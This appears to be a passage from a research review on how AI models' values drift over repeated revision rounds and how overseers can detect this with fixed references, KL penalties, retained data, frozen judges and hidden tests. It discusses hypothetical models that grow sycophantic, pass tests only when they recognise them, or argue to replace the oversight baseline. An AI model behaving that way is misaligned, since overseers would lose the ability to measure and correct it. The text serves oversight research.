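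Every model opposed becoming more deceptive, harmful or power-seeking. The correlations were highest for GPT-5-Mini (0.73) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.72) and lowest for Grok 4.1 (0.04, which couldn't be distinguished from zero). When Grok 4.1 was asked repeatedly about becoming "more scheming", one answer was strongly opposed and another was strongly in favor.

Some of this is a preference for pleasant words. "Honest" sounds nicer than "deceptive", regardless of what it implies about alignment. Controlling for how positive people find each word reduced the correlations of the 16 non-Grok models by 31 to 77 per cent, but they stayed above zero. The correlations of all six Grok models became negative, four of them significantly.

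The author concluded that alignment is a target companies train for, because a natural attractor should have drawn in Grok too. One commenter objected that xAI may have deliberately trained Grok away from such an attractor, and cited Elon Musk's complaint that it was hard to keep the model away from two opposite political extremes. The author replied that an attractor could still exist but couldn't be very strong if one company's training overcame it.

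The survey doesn't test for a basin in Christiano's sense, because it doesn't disturb a model or repeat the questions after a change. The questions also have no stopping point, so a model that answers "5" to becoming more honest might give the same answer at any level of honesty. The answer therefore doesn't show what level the model would return to. The questions resemble preference pairs in this respect.

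The survey's results on corrigibility are less encouraging than its headline figures. Most models' answers favored becoming more helpful, honest and ethical, with averages between 3.9 and 5. The averages for "controllable", "obedient" and "submissive" ranged from 1.2 to 3.8, except that Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.6 for becoming more controllable. But the author scored "meek" and "docile" as signs of alignment, and a system can assist correction without being either. A model that would report a bad side effect to its overseers might well give a low score to becoming more submissive.

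The models' answers may also say little about how they behave. GPT-4o somewhat opposed becoming more sycophantic, although people have criticised it for sycophancy more than any other model. The candour model would probably say no if asked whether it wanted to defer more to mistaken users, because that is the approved answer and the model can give it without disagreeing with anyone.

There is evidence that a model's description of itself can change to reflect its training, at least when training changes the model a lot. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models on data known to cause emergent misalignment and then on data known to reverse it. They found that the models' awareness of their own behaviour shifted when they were realigned. So a model may be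 able to report some of what a round of training did to it. However, a slight reluctance to disagree is a subtler change than general misalignment, and it interferes with the model's report.

*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* proposes a better experiment, in which developers would ask models whether they want a modification, try to train it in, and measure whether the models that had opposed it were harder to change. If they were, stated preferences would help predict the size and direction of residuals; otherwise, overseers could ignore those preferences when planning a round of revisions.

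### When the text and the weights change together

Stroganov's experiment changed the principles but not the model's weights. *Governance in Motion* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) changes both. A model's behaviour shifts during training, and rules written beforehand may not cover the new failures. The paper's method, COCOA, therefore keeps revising a constitution in response to the model's behaviour and trains the model to comply with the revised text. In a later stage, the resulting constitution guides reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its answers.

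The loop resembles revision rounds more closely than anything else in this section, because an error in the weights can change the text, which then affects the weights. Suppose the model starts giving way to mistaken users. A revision that adds a rule against this could reduce the error in the next round of training, but one that rewrites the existing rule to fit the model's behaviour could make the error permanent, because the text and the behaviour would then agree perfectly. The model's measured compliance with its current constitution would improve in both cases.

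Huang and colleagues report results on outside measures of safety, which are harder to satisfy just by adapting the rules to the model's failures. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the StrongReject score rose from 0.741 to 0.935 (higher is safer), and accuracy on Safe-RLHF rose from 77.76 to 90.64 per cent. These scores are close to those of much larger models, and the method needed no human annotations. On the kinds of request that these benchmarks cover, the revisions evidently did more than adapt the rules in this way.

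Neither score measures drift from the original principles. A constitution can become much stricter about dangerous requests while it loses or weakens clauses on other subjects. For example, a final constitution with no clause about contradicting mistaken users could earn the same 0.935. A model can also gain points just by refusing more, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The scores also don't distinguish changes that overseers would have approved from changes they wouldn't.

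## Checkpoints and fixed references

To measure how far a model or its principles have drifted, overseers need something that stays the same while the model changes. A fixed reference is anything developers freeze at the start and use in every round, such as the original model, its training data, a judge or a set of test questions. A moving reference is one they replace each round, usually with the previous version of the model.

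### Slow drift between neighbouring versions

Suppose the original candour model fails to contradict mistaken users 10 per cent of the time, and each round raises this rate by one percentage point. The overseers test every version on 400 questions. The standard error of the difference between the first two versions is

√(0.10 × 0.90/400 + 0.11 × 0.89/400) ≈ 0.022

so one round's change is about half a standard error, and nobody could tell it from noise. The next seven changes look just as harmless. By then the rate is 18 per cent, eight points above the original. The standard error of that comparison is only slightly larger, at 0.024, so the rise is about 3.3 standard errors.

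If the overseers reject any version that scores more than two standard errors below its reference, they would reject the first new version about 6 per cent of the time when comparing it with the version before it. They would reject it 2 per cent of the time even if nothing had changed. They would reject the eighth version about 90 per cent of the time if they compared it with the original. They would need about 7,500 questions for a one-point change to equal two standard errors.

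They could instead add up the eight small differences. This works if they test each version only once, because the intermediate scores cancel and leave the last score minus the first. If they write fresh questions for every comparison, and so test most versions twice, the errors add up too, and the eight-point total is only about 1.2 standard errors.

These figures treat all the answers as independent. Asking both versions the same questions usually makes a comparison more precise, but an eight-point change is still easier to detect than a one-point change. Comparing a version with the original doesn't show which round caused a fault, so overseers have reason to compare it with the previous version too.

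### Saved checkpoints and rollback

Developers who save a checkpoint after every round can restore an earlier version when a test fails. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *SAHOO*, a framework for monitoring systems that repeatedly improve themselves, in case undesirable changes accumulate. But repair alone may not be enough. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares ways of choosing the starting weights for each new iteration of training on human preferences. These methods couldn't recover some runs that were strongly over-optimised, meaning that the model exploited flaws in the learned reward.

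Rollback works best when one round has gone badly wrong. In the 400-question example, the fault typically exceeds two standard errors only after five rounds, and no single round caused it. Restoring the original model would remove the fault along with five approved revisions. The developers would then have to train those revisions again, and if the training data had the same slant, the fault would return at the same rate. To correct a steady bias, the developers have to change how they train.

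Restoring earlier weights does not undo the drifted model's other effects. The model may have drafted principles, written training data or changed its overseers' minds. Developers therefore need to save the principles, the training data and the reasons for each approval with every checkpoint. After a rollback, they also need to review whatever the discarded versions wrote.

Reset training in effect rolls the weights back every round. This prevented most of the growth in Roe and colleagues' preference experiments, but it also restores habits that overseers have since voted to change.

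### Penalties for moving away from a reference model

Developers can also use a saved model during training, by penalising the new model for answering differently. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the new model gives answer x with probability P(x) and the reference model gives it with probability Q(x), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the reference model rarely gave. Training then maximises

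average reward − β × KL(P‖Q)

where β determines how much the penalty counts. Bhatia and colleagues found that weakening such a penalty allowed larger shifts in a model's opinions.

Suppose developers go further and cap the divergence in each round at 0.02. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is then at most √(KL/2), here √0.01 = 0.1. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to any set of answers. If the candour model contradicted mistaken users half the time before the round, it must still do so at least 40 per cent of the time afterwards.

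When the reference moves, these distances can add up. After ten rounds the guaranteed bound is 10 × 0.1 = 1, which rules out no change at all, since no probability can change by more than 1. If every round reduced disagreement as much as the limit allowed, the share of cases in which the model contradicted a mistaken user would fall from 50 per cent to about 40 after one round, 14 after four and 0.2 after seven, even though each round stayed within the limit. If the same limit applied to the divergence from the original model, the share could never fall below about 40 per cent.

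A per-round limit protects better against noise than against bias, because changes in random directions would partly cancel. The same is true of a penalty without a hard limit. As with repeated selection by a judge, ten rounds with a moving reference can have the same effect as one round with a tenth of the penalty.

Even with a fixed reference, a limit on the average divergence can allow a large change in rare situations. If mistaken overseers appear in only 1 per cent of training prompts, the model could go from contradicting them half the time to never doing so, and add only about 0.007 to the average. Developers can prevent this by measuring the divergence separately on the prompts where it matters, if they know which those are.

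### Keeping the original data

Original data can also keep a model from drifting, according to research on model collapse, the degradation that can occur when generative models are trained on the outputs of earlier models over successive generations. Rare features tend to disappear first. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises earlier work in which rare events from the original data vanished and the models' behaviour narrowed.

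Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained sequences of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each new model started from scratch, and its predecessor generated new stories for its training data. When the new stories replaced the earlier ones, the error on the original kind of story rose from one model to the next. When the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell. Models still got worse, though more slowly, when the dataset grew just as fast but contained only generated stories, so the larger dataset wasn't the whole explanation.

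The same paper proves a version of this result for linear regression. If one round of fitting produces an expected squared error of E, then after n rounds the error is:

- nE if new data replace the old
- E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if data accumulate

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The newest batch is 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise has 1/n of the effect on the model, and squaring this gives 1/n².

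The noise in this theorem averages zero, but residuals may share a direction. If every batch also carried a bias of 0.02, the biases would add up to 0.02 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). After 50 rounds the sum is about 0.09, compared with 1.00 if each batch replaced the last. The sum has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that retaining data would still be a strong defence.

Accumulating data worked less well for images. In a sequence of models that generated faces, it slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The later models still varied major features such as gender but no longer seemed to produce details such as glasses. A chatbot's habit of contradicting its overseers may be a similarly minor feature of its training data, and could be lost in the same way.

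Researchers disagree about how much original data is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a lower bound on the damage when generated data entirely replace real data that follow a bell curve. After T generations, the expected total variation distance from the real distribution is at least 1 − exp(−T²d/(128πn)), where d is the effective number of dimensions and n is the smallest sample size. With 100 samples per dimension, this bound is about 1 per cent after 20 generations and 22 per cent after 100. The paper also claims that retaining even 1 per cent real data changes the result qualitatively. By contrast, *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

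These claims are compatible, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. *Position* (2025), a paper on the different meanings of "model collapse", points to guarantees that error probably won't grow without limit when data accumulate, even if the human share shrinks towards zero. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation takes in so much synthetic data that the final model is still worse than one trained only on real data. One alternative it describes, which Bertrand and colleagues analysed, adds only the latest model's output to the real data.

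More recent work mostly adds checks to the retained data. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), every model starts from the same base and trains on all the verified data so far, with a strong labeller supplying the answers. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) also finds that real data have a stabilising effect. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the known remedies assume developers control the training loop, know which model generated the data or have labels. In revision rounds, developers control the loop but have no labels for the values the model should now have. The original data record the values the model started with, so developers would have to remove or rewrite the examples that later approvals had made obsolete.

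### A judge that doesn't change

A frozen judge applies the same standards in every round. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models for chemistry, freezes its judge partly so that any improvement must come from the model rather than a change in the scoring.

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, compared fixed filters with self-judging over five rounds. In each round, a model wrote programs, a filter chose 5,000 of them, and the model trained on those. The fixed filters checked whether a program compiled, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive. In self-judging, the current model scored its own programs and kept the best quarter. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, a test of programming, using whichever filter of each kind finished highest:

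| Model | Before training | No filter | Fixed filter | Self-judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model ended well below its starting point. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs external checks, but three of the four models finished better with self-judging than with the fixed filters. On a second benchmark, MBPP+, two of the models did best with no filter at all. The experiment gives better evidence that the compile check kept programs runnable. In the last round for Qwen2.5-Coder, 90 per cent of the programs that passed the check ran successfully, compared with 33 per cent of unfiltered programs and 32 per cent of those the model had chosen itself. Even with the check, the model still lost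 most of its ability to solve problems.

Song and colleagues also prove that filtering has no effect if a self-judge gives the same score to everything the current model is likely to write. Their self-judge showed signs of this, as its acceptance scores rose while the programs were correct less often. The candour model's judge would approve every hesitant draft if it had learned to score hesitation as politeness.

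Freezing a judge has drawbacks, though. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a model and its judge together, and finds that with a frozen judge, progress stops once the model reaches the limit of what the judge can evaluate and the judge's scores no longer separate good answers from bad ones. In *RecurSE* (2026), a frozen checker also stopped producing gains early. With a much larger frozen checker, results were competitive on one test but reached only 79.8 per cent on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 85.9 per cent when the checker changed with the model. In *JET* (2026), an evolved judge's errors were about a quarter smaller than a fixed rubric's on partly completed tasks, but the fixed rubric was more accurate on complete failures.

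These papers measure ability, so developers can use correct answers or completed tasks to check whether the new judge is better. They seldom have such a check for a judge of values, but they could still let it change and use the frozen judge to monitor it. Song and colleagues prove that if the two judges' acceptance probabilities never differ by more than ε, and the frozen judge accepts at least a share z of the candidates, the data they select differ by at most 2ε/z on a scale from 0 to 2. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.2 if the frozen judge accepts half the candidates, but 1 if it accepts only a tenth, so a strict judge needs closer monitoring. The proof requires the judges to agree to within ε on every possible candidate, but overseers can check only a sample.

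### A hidden test for self-written edits

In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) say they used a fixed external test because repeated self-training can cause drift. They had Qwen3.8-27B change its own weights over five generations. In each generation, the model examined its right and wrong answers to mathematics problems and wrote programs that made small, structured changes to its weights. Eight independent sessions each produced one edit. The researchers tested every edit on 500 problems that the model never saw, merged the edit with the largest gain over the current model, and let the edited model write the next edits. If no edit improved on the current model, they merged nothing.

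The score on the hidden test rose from 73.95 to 76.45 per cent. Each edit was compared only with the current version, but the test questions stayed the same, so the separate gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.70 points add up to the total. The fifth generation produced no improvement. On another 500 problems, which were not used to choose the edits, the score rose from 76.30 to 77.75 per cent.

The smaller gain on the separate problems suggests that luck contributed to the larger one. Zhang and Li scored four answers to each problem, so the gain of 0.10 points amounts to two more correct answers out of 2,000. Choosing the best of eight candidates also favours lucky ones. If all eight edits had only added independent noise, the best would still have scored about 1.4 standard errors above the current model, on average. Zhang and Li give no margin of error for either total.

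The test measures only mathematics, so an edit that made the model slightly better at algebra and slightly less willing to admit mistakes would have passed. Developers could also require each edit to preserve scores on refusals, honesty and readiness to disagree. They would need to compare those scores with the original model's, not just the previous version's, or small losses of honesty could accumulate without any single edit failing.

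Zhang and Li also limit the size of each edit to a tenth of the size of the weights it changes, but they measure this against the current weights rather than the original ones. If every edit reached the limit and pushed the same weights in the same direction, the total change could be 61 per cent of their original size after five edits and 114 per cent after eight. Zhang and Li store each accepted edit separately, so developers can inspect or remove it. Removing an early edit would require new tests, since the later edits passed their tests with it in place.

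### Measuring drift from the first version

Sahoo and colleagues compare every version with the first, so they can detect small changes between cycles that add up to a large one. They tested Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks, split equally among programming, mathematics and truthfulness, with up to 20 cycles of improvement per task. Their drift index compares answers with the original ones in meaning, vocabulary, layout and statistical distribution, and gives meaning the most weight.

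A run stops if the drift index exceeds a threshold, if the estimated risk of losing earlier gains is too high, or if an answer satisfies none of its constraints. It also stops after three cycles with almost no change in quality, or when it reaches the cycle limit. Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35, below the threshold of 0.44. Quality scores rose by 18.3 per cent in programming, 16.8 per cent in mathematics and 3.8 per cent in truthfulness.

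The researchers found no constraint violations in programming or mathematics, but 170 across the 63 truthfulness tasks, including 91 fabrications and 48 cases of overconfidence. The rule on constraints ends a run only when an answer breaks all of them, so a single fabrication doesn't trigger it. A computer can check whether a program is valid Python much more reliably than whether an answer is too confident, and the candour model needs the second kind of check.

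The study provides little evidence about changes to a model's weights. Sahoo and colleagues refer to an improved model after each cycle, but they obtain it by giving the model a prompt based on feedback about its last answer, and they describe no update to the weights. They ran no version without the safeguards, so their results can't show how much drift the safeguards prevented. They also report conflicting figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5 per cent in one place and 91.5 per cent in another.

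The index also counts improvement as drift. If the model replaces a wrong answer with a right one, the meaning changes and the index rises. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model was misaligned, the index measures distance from a bad starting point.

### When the original is wrong or out of date

A penalty for departing from the original model resists approved changes as well as errors. After the first candour revision, it would push readiness to disagree back up from 4 to 5, which corrects an error, but it would also push candour back down from 7 to 5, which undoes the approved change. As the overseers approve more revisions, changes they wanted make up more of what the penalty resists.

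They can partly solve this by comparing the model with the approved target instead. For every revision they approve, they would write down which scores should change and by how much, and assume the others should stay the same. The candour revision would be recorded as "+2 candour", so the next test would flag the one-point drop in readiness to disagree. They could also add examples of the approved behaviour to the retained data.

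This record contains only what people thought to measure and write down. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) studied three generations of synthetic data from a small model. One way of balancing the data reduced bias in later tasks by 91 per cent on average, even where a measure based on the model's internal representations of text seemed to show more bias. Overseers who had recorded only the second measure might have undone a change that worked. The record also can't show that the overseers approved the wrong thing. Original versions help with that by letting people ask what they would have thought of the present model before it began advising them.

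### Frozen words and changing readers

Freezing a written principle doesn't freeze its interpretation. Suppose the principle says the model should "contradict users when the facts are clear". The candour model could follow it in every round while treating the facts as clear in fewer and fewer cases. The overseers' interpretation may shift too, especially if the model explains the principle to them.

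One remedy is to keep decided cases with the text. If the overseers recorded at the start that a model should correct a user who gives the wrong dose of a common medicine, a later reader can't easily explain that case away. Overseers can also keep the original model, give it and the current model the same frozen text and a new case, and look into any disagreement. The original model may be less capable and may have misread the text, so the current reading could be better. But the overseers can then choose deliberately between the two readings, when otherwise they might not have noticed a change.

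### Tests that wear out

A test can lose its value when developers use it in every round. The model may learn the answers, or developers may keep choosing versions that happen to do well on those questions. Zhang and Li kept the problems hidden, but later editing sessions received the results of earlier edits, including the ID numbers of the problems each edit had fixed or broken. Over five generations, up to 40 candidates took the same test.

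Developers can avoid part of this by saving the original model and writing 400 new questions each round to put to both the original and the current version. Neither version has seen the questions, and the comparison still measures all the change since the original. Developers can also reserve some questions that they never use for choosing between versions, as Zhang and Li did with their separate 500 problems.

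New questions don't help if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. For example, a model that contradicts users only when the exchange looks like a test would pass both old and new questions. Overseers could draw questions from real conversations to make tests harder to detect, but they can't be sure that the model won't detect them.

### Authority to replace the reference

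A reference eventually becomes obsolete, and whoever replaces it can erase the evidence of drift. If the overseers adopt the eighth version of the candour model as the new baseline, its 18 per cent failure rate becomes normal and measured drift falls to zero. A model with a residual could sincerely argue for this by saying that the old baseline no longer reflects what people want. The model under test therefore shouldn't make the decision, and the overseers should keep the old reference available after replacing it.

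In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) discuss who should have this authority over an AI system's written principles, using a national model for Denmark as their example. The principles must be hard enough to change that they can constrain people, but without any revision they would eventually misrepresent the society they are written for. The authors would keep basic commitments, such as human rights, relatively fixed and regularly revise more practical provisions. Citizens would propose and challenge provisions, and a committee would decide on them.

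The committee would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision keeps the minority's wording beside the majority's and records who supported each and why. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves the matter to those who apply it. This record would make it easier to reconstruct the approved target during revision rounds. If a third of the overseers had objected that more hedging would make the model too deferential, their objection would still be in the text when the overseers next considered a change.

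Beltoft and colleagues tested whether hostile participants could take over by simulating 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, with half the seats reserved for developers, whom they assumed to be honest. When 55 per cent of citizens were trying to insert harmful provisions, the committee kept those provisions below 10 per cent of the text in at least 95 per cent of runs. When at least three quarters of citizens were hostile, the outcome depended mostly on the developers' share of seats. Developers with 75 per cent of the seats kept the text almost free of harmful provisions, but those with 25 per cent could not.

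Much of this follows from the simulation's assumptions. Honest developers will protect the text if they hold most of the seats, but the simulation can't show whether developers deserve that trust, and giving them the majority leaves citizens with less power. The simulation also made a fifth of newly settled provisions permanent, so any harmful ones among them could never be reviewed.

Even with no hostile citizens, an average of 465 items were still awaiting review after 100 rounds, because the committee could consider only 20 per round. A model can draft proposals much faster than citizens can, so overseers who had to review every change to the reference would soon face a similar queue. Beltoft and colleagues also concede that the first step can't be fully legitimate, since nobody has the authority to approve the founding procedure before it exists. The first reference in a series of revision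 rounds, which the developers have to choose themselves, has the same problem.
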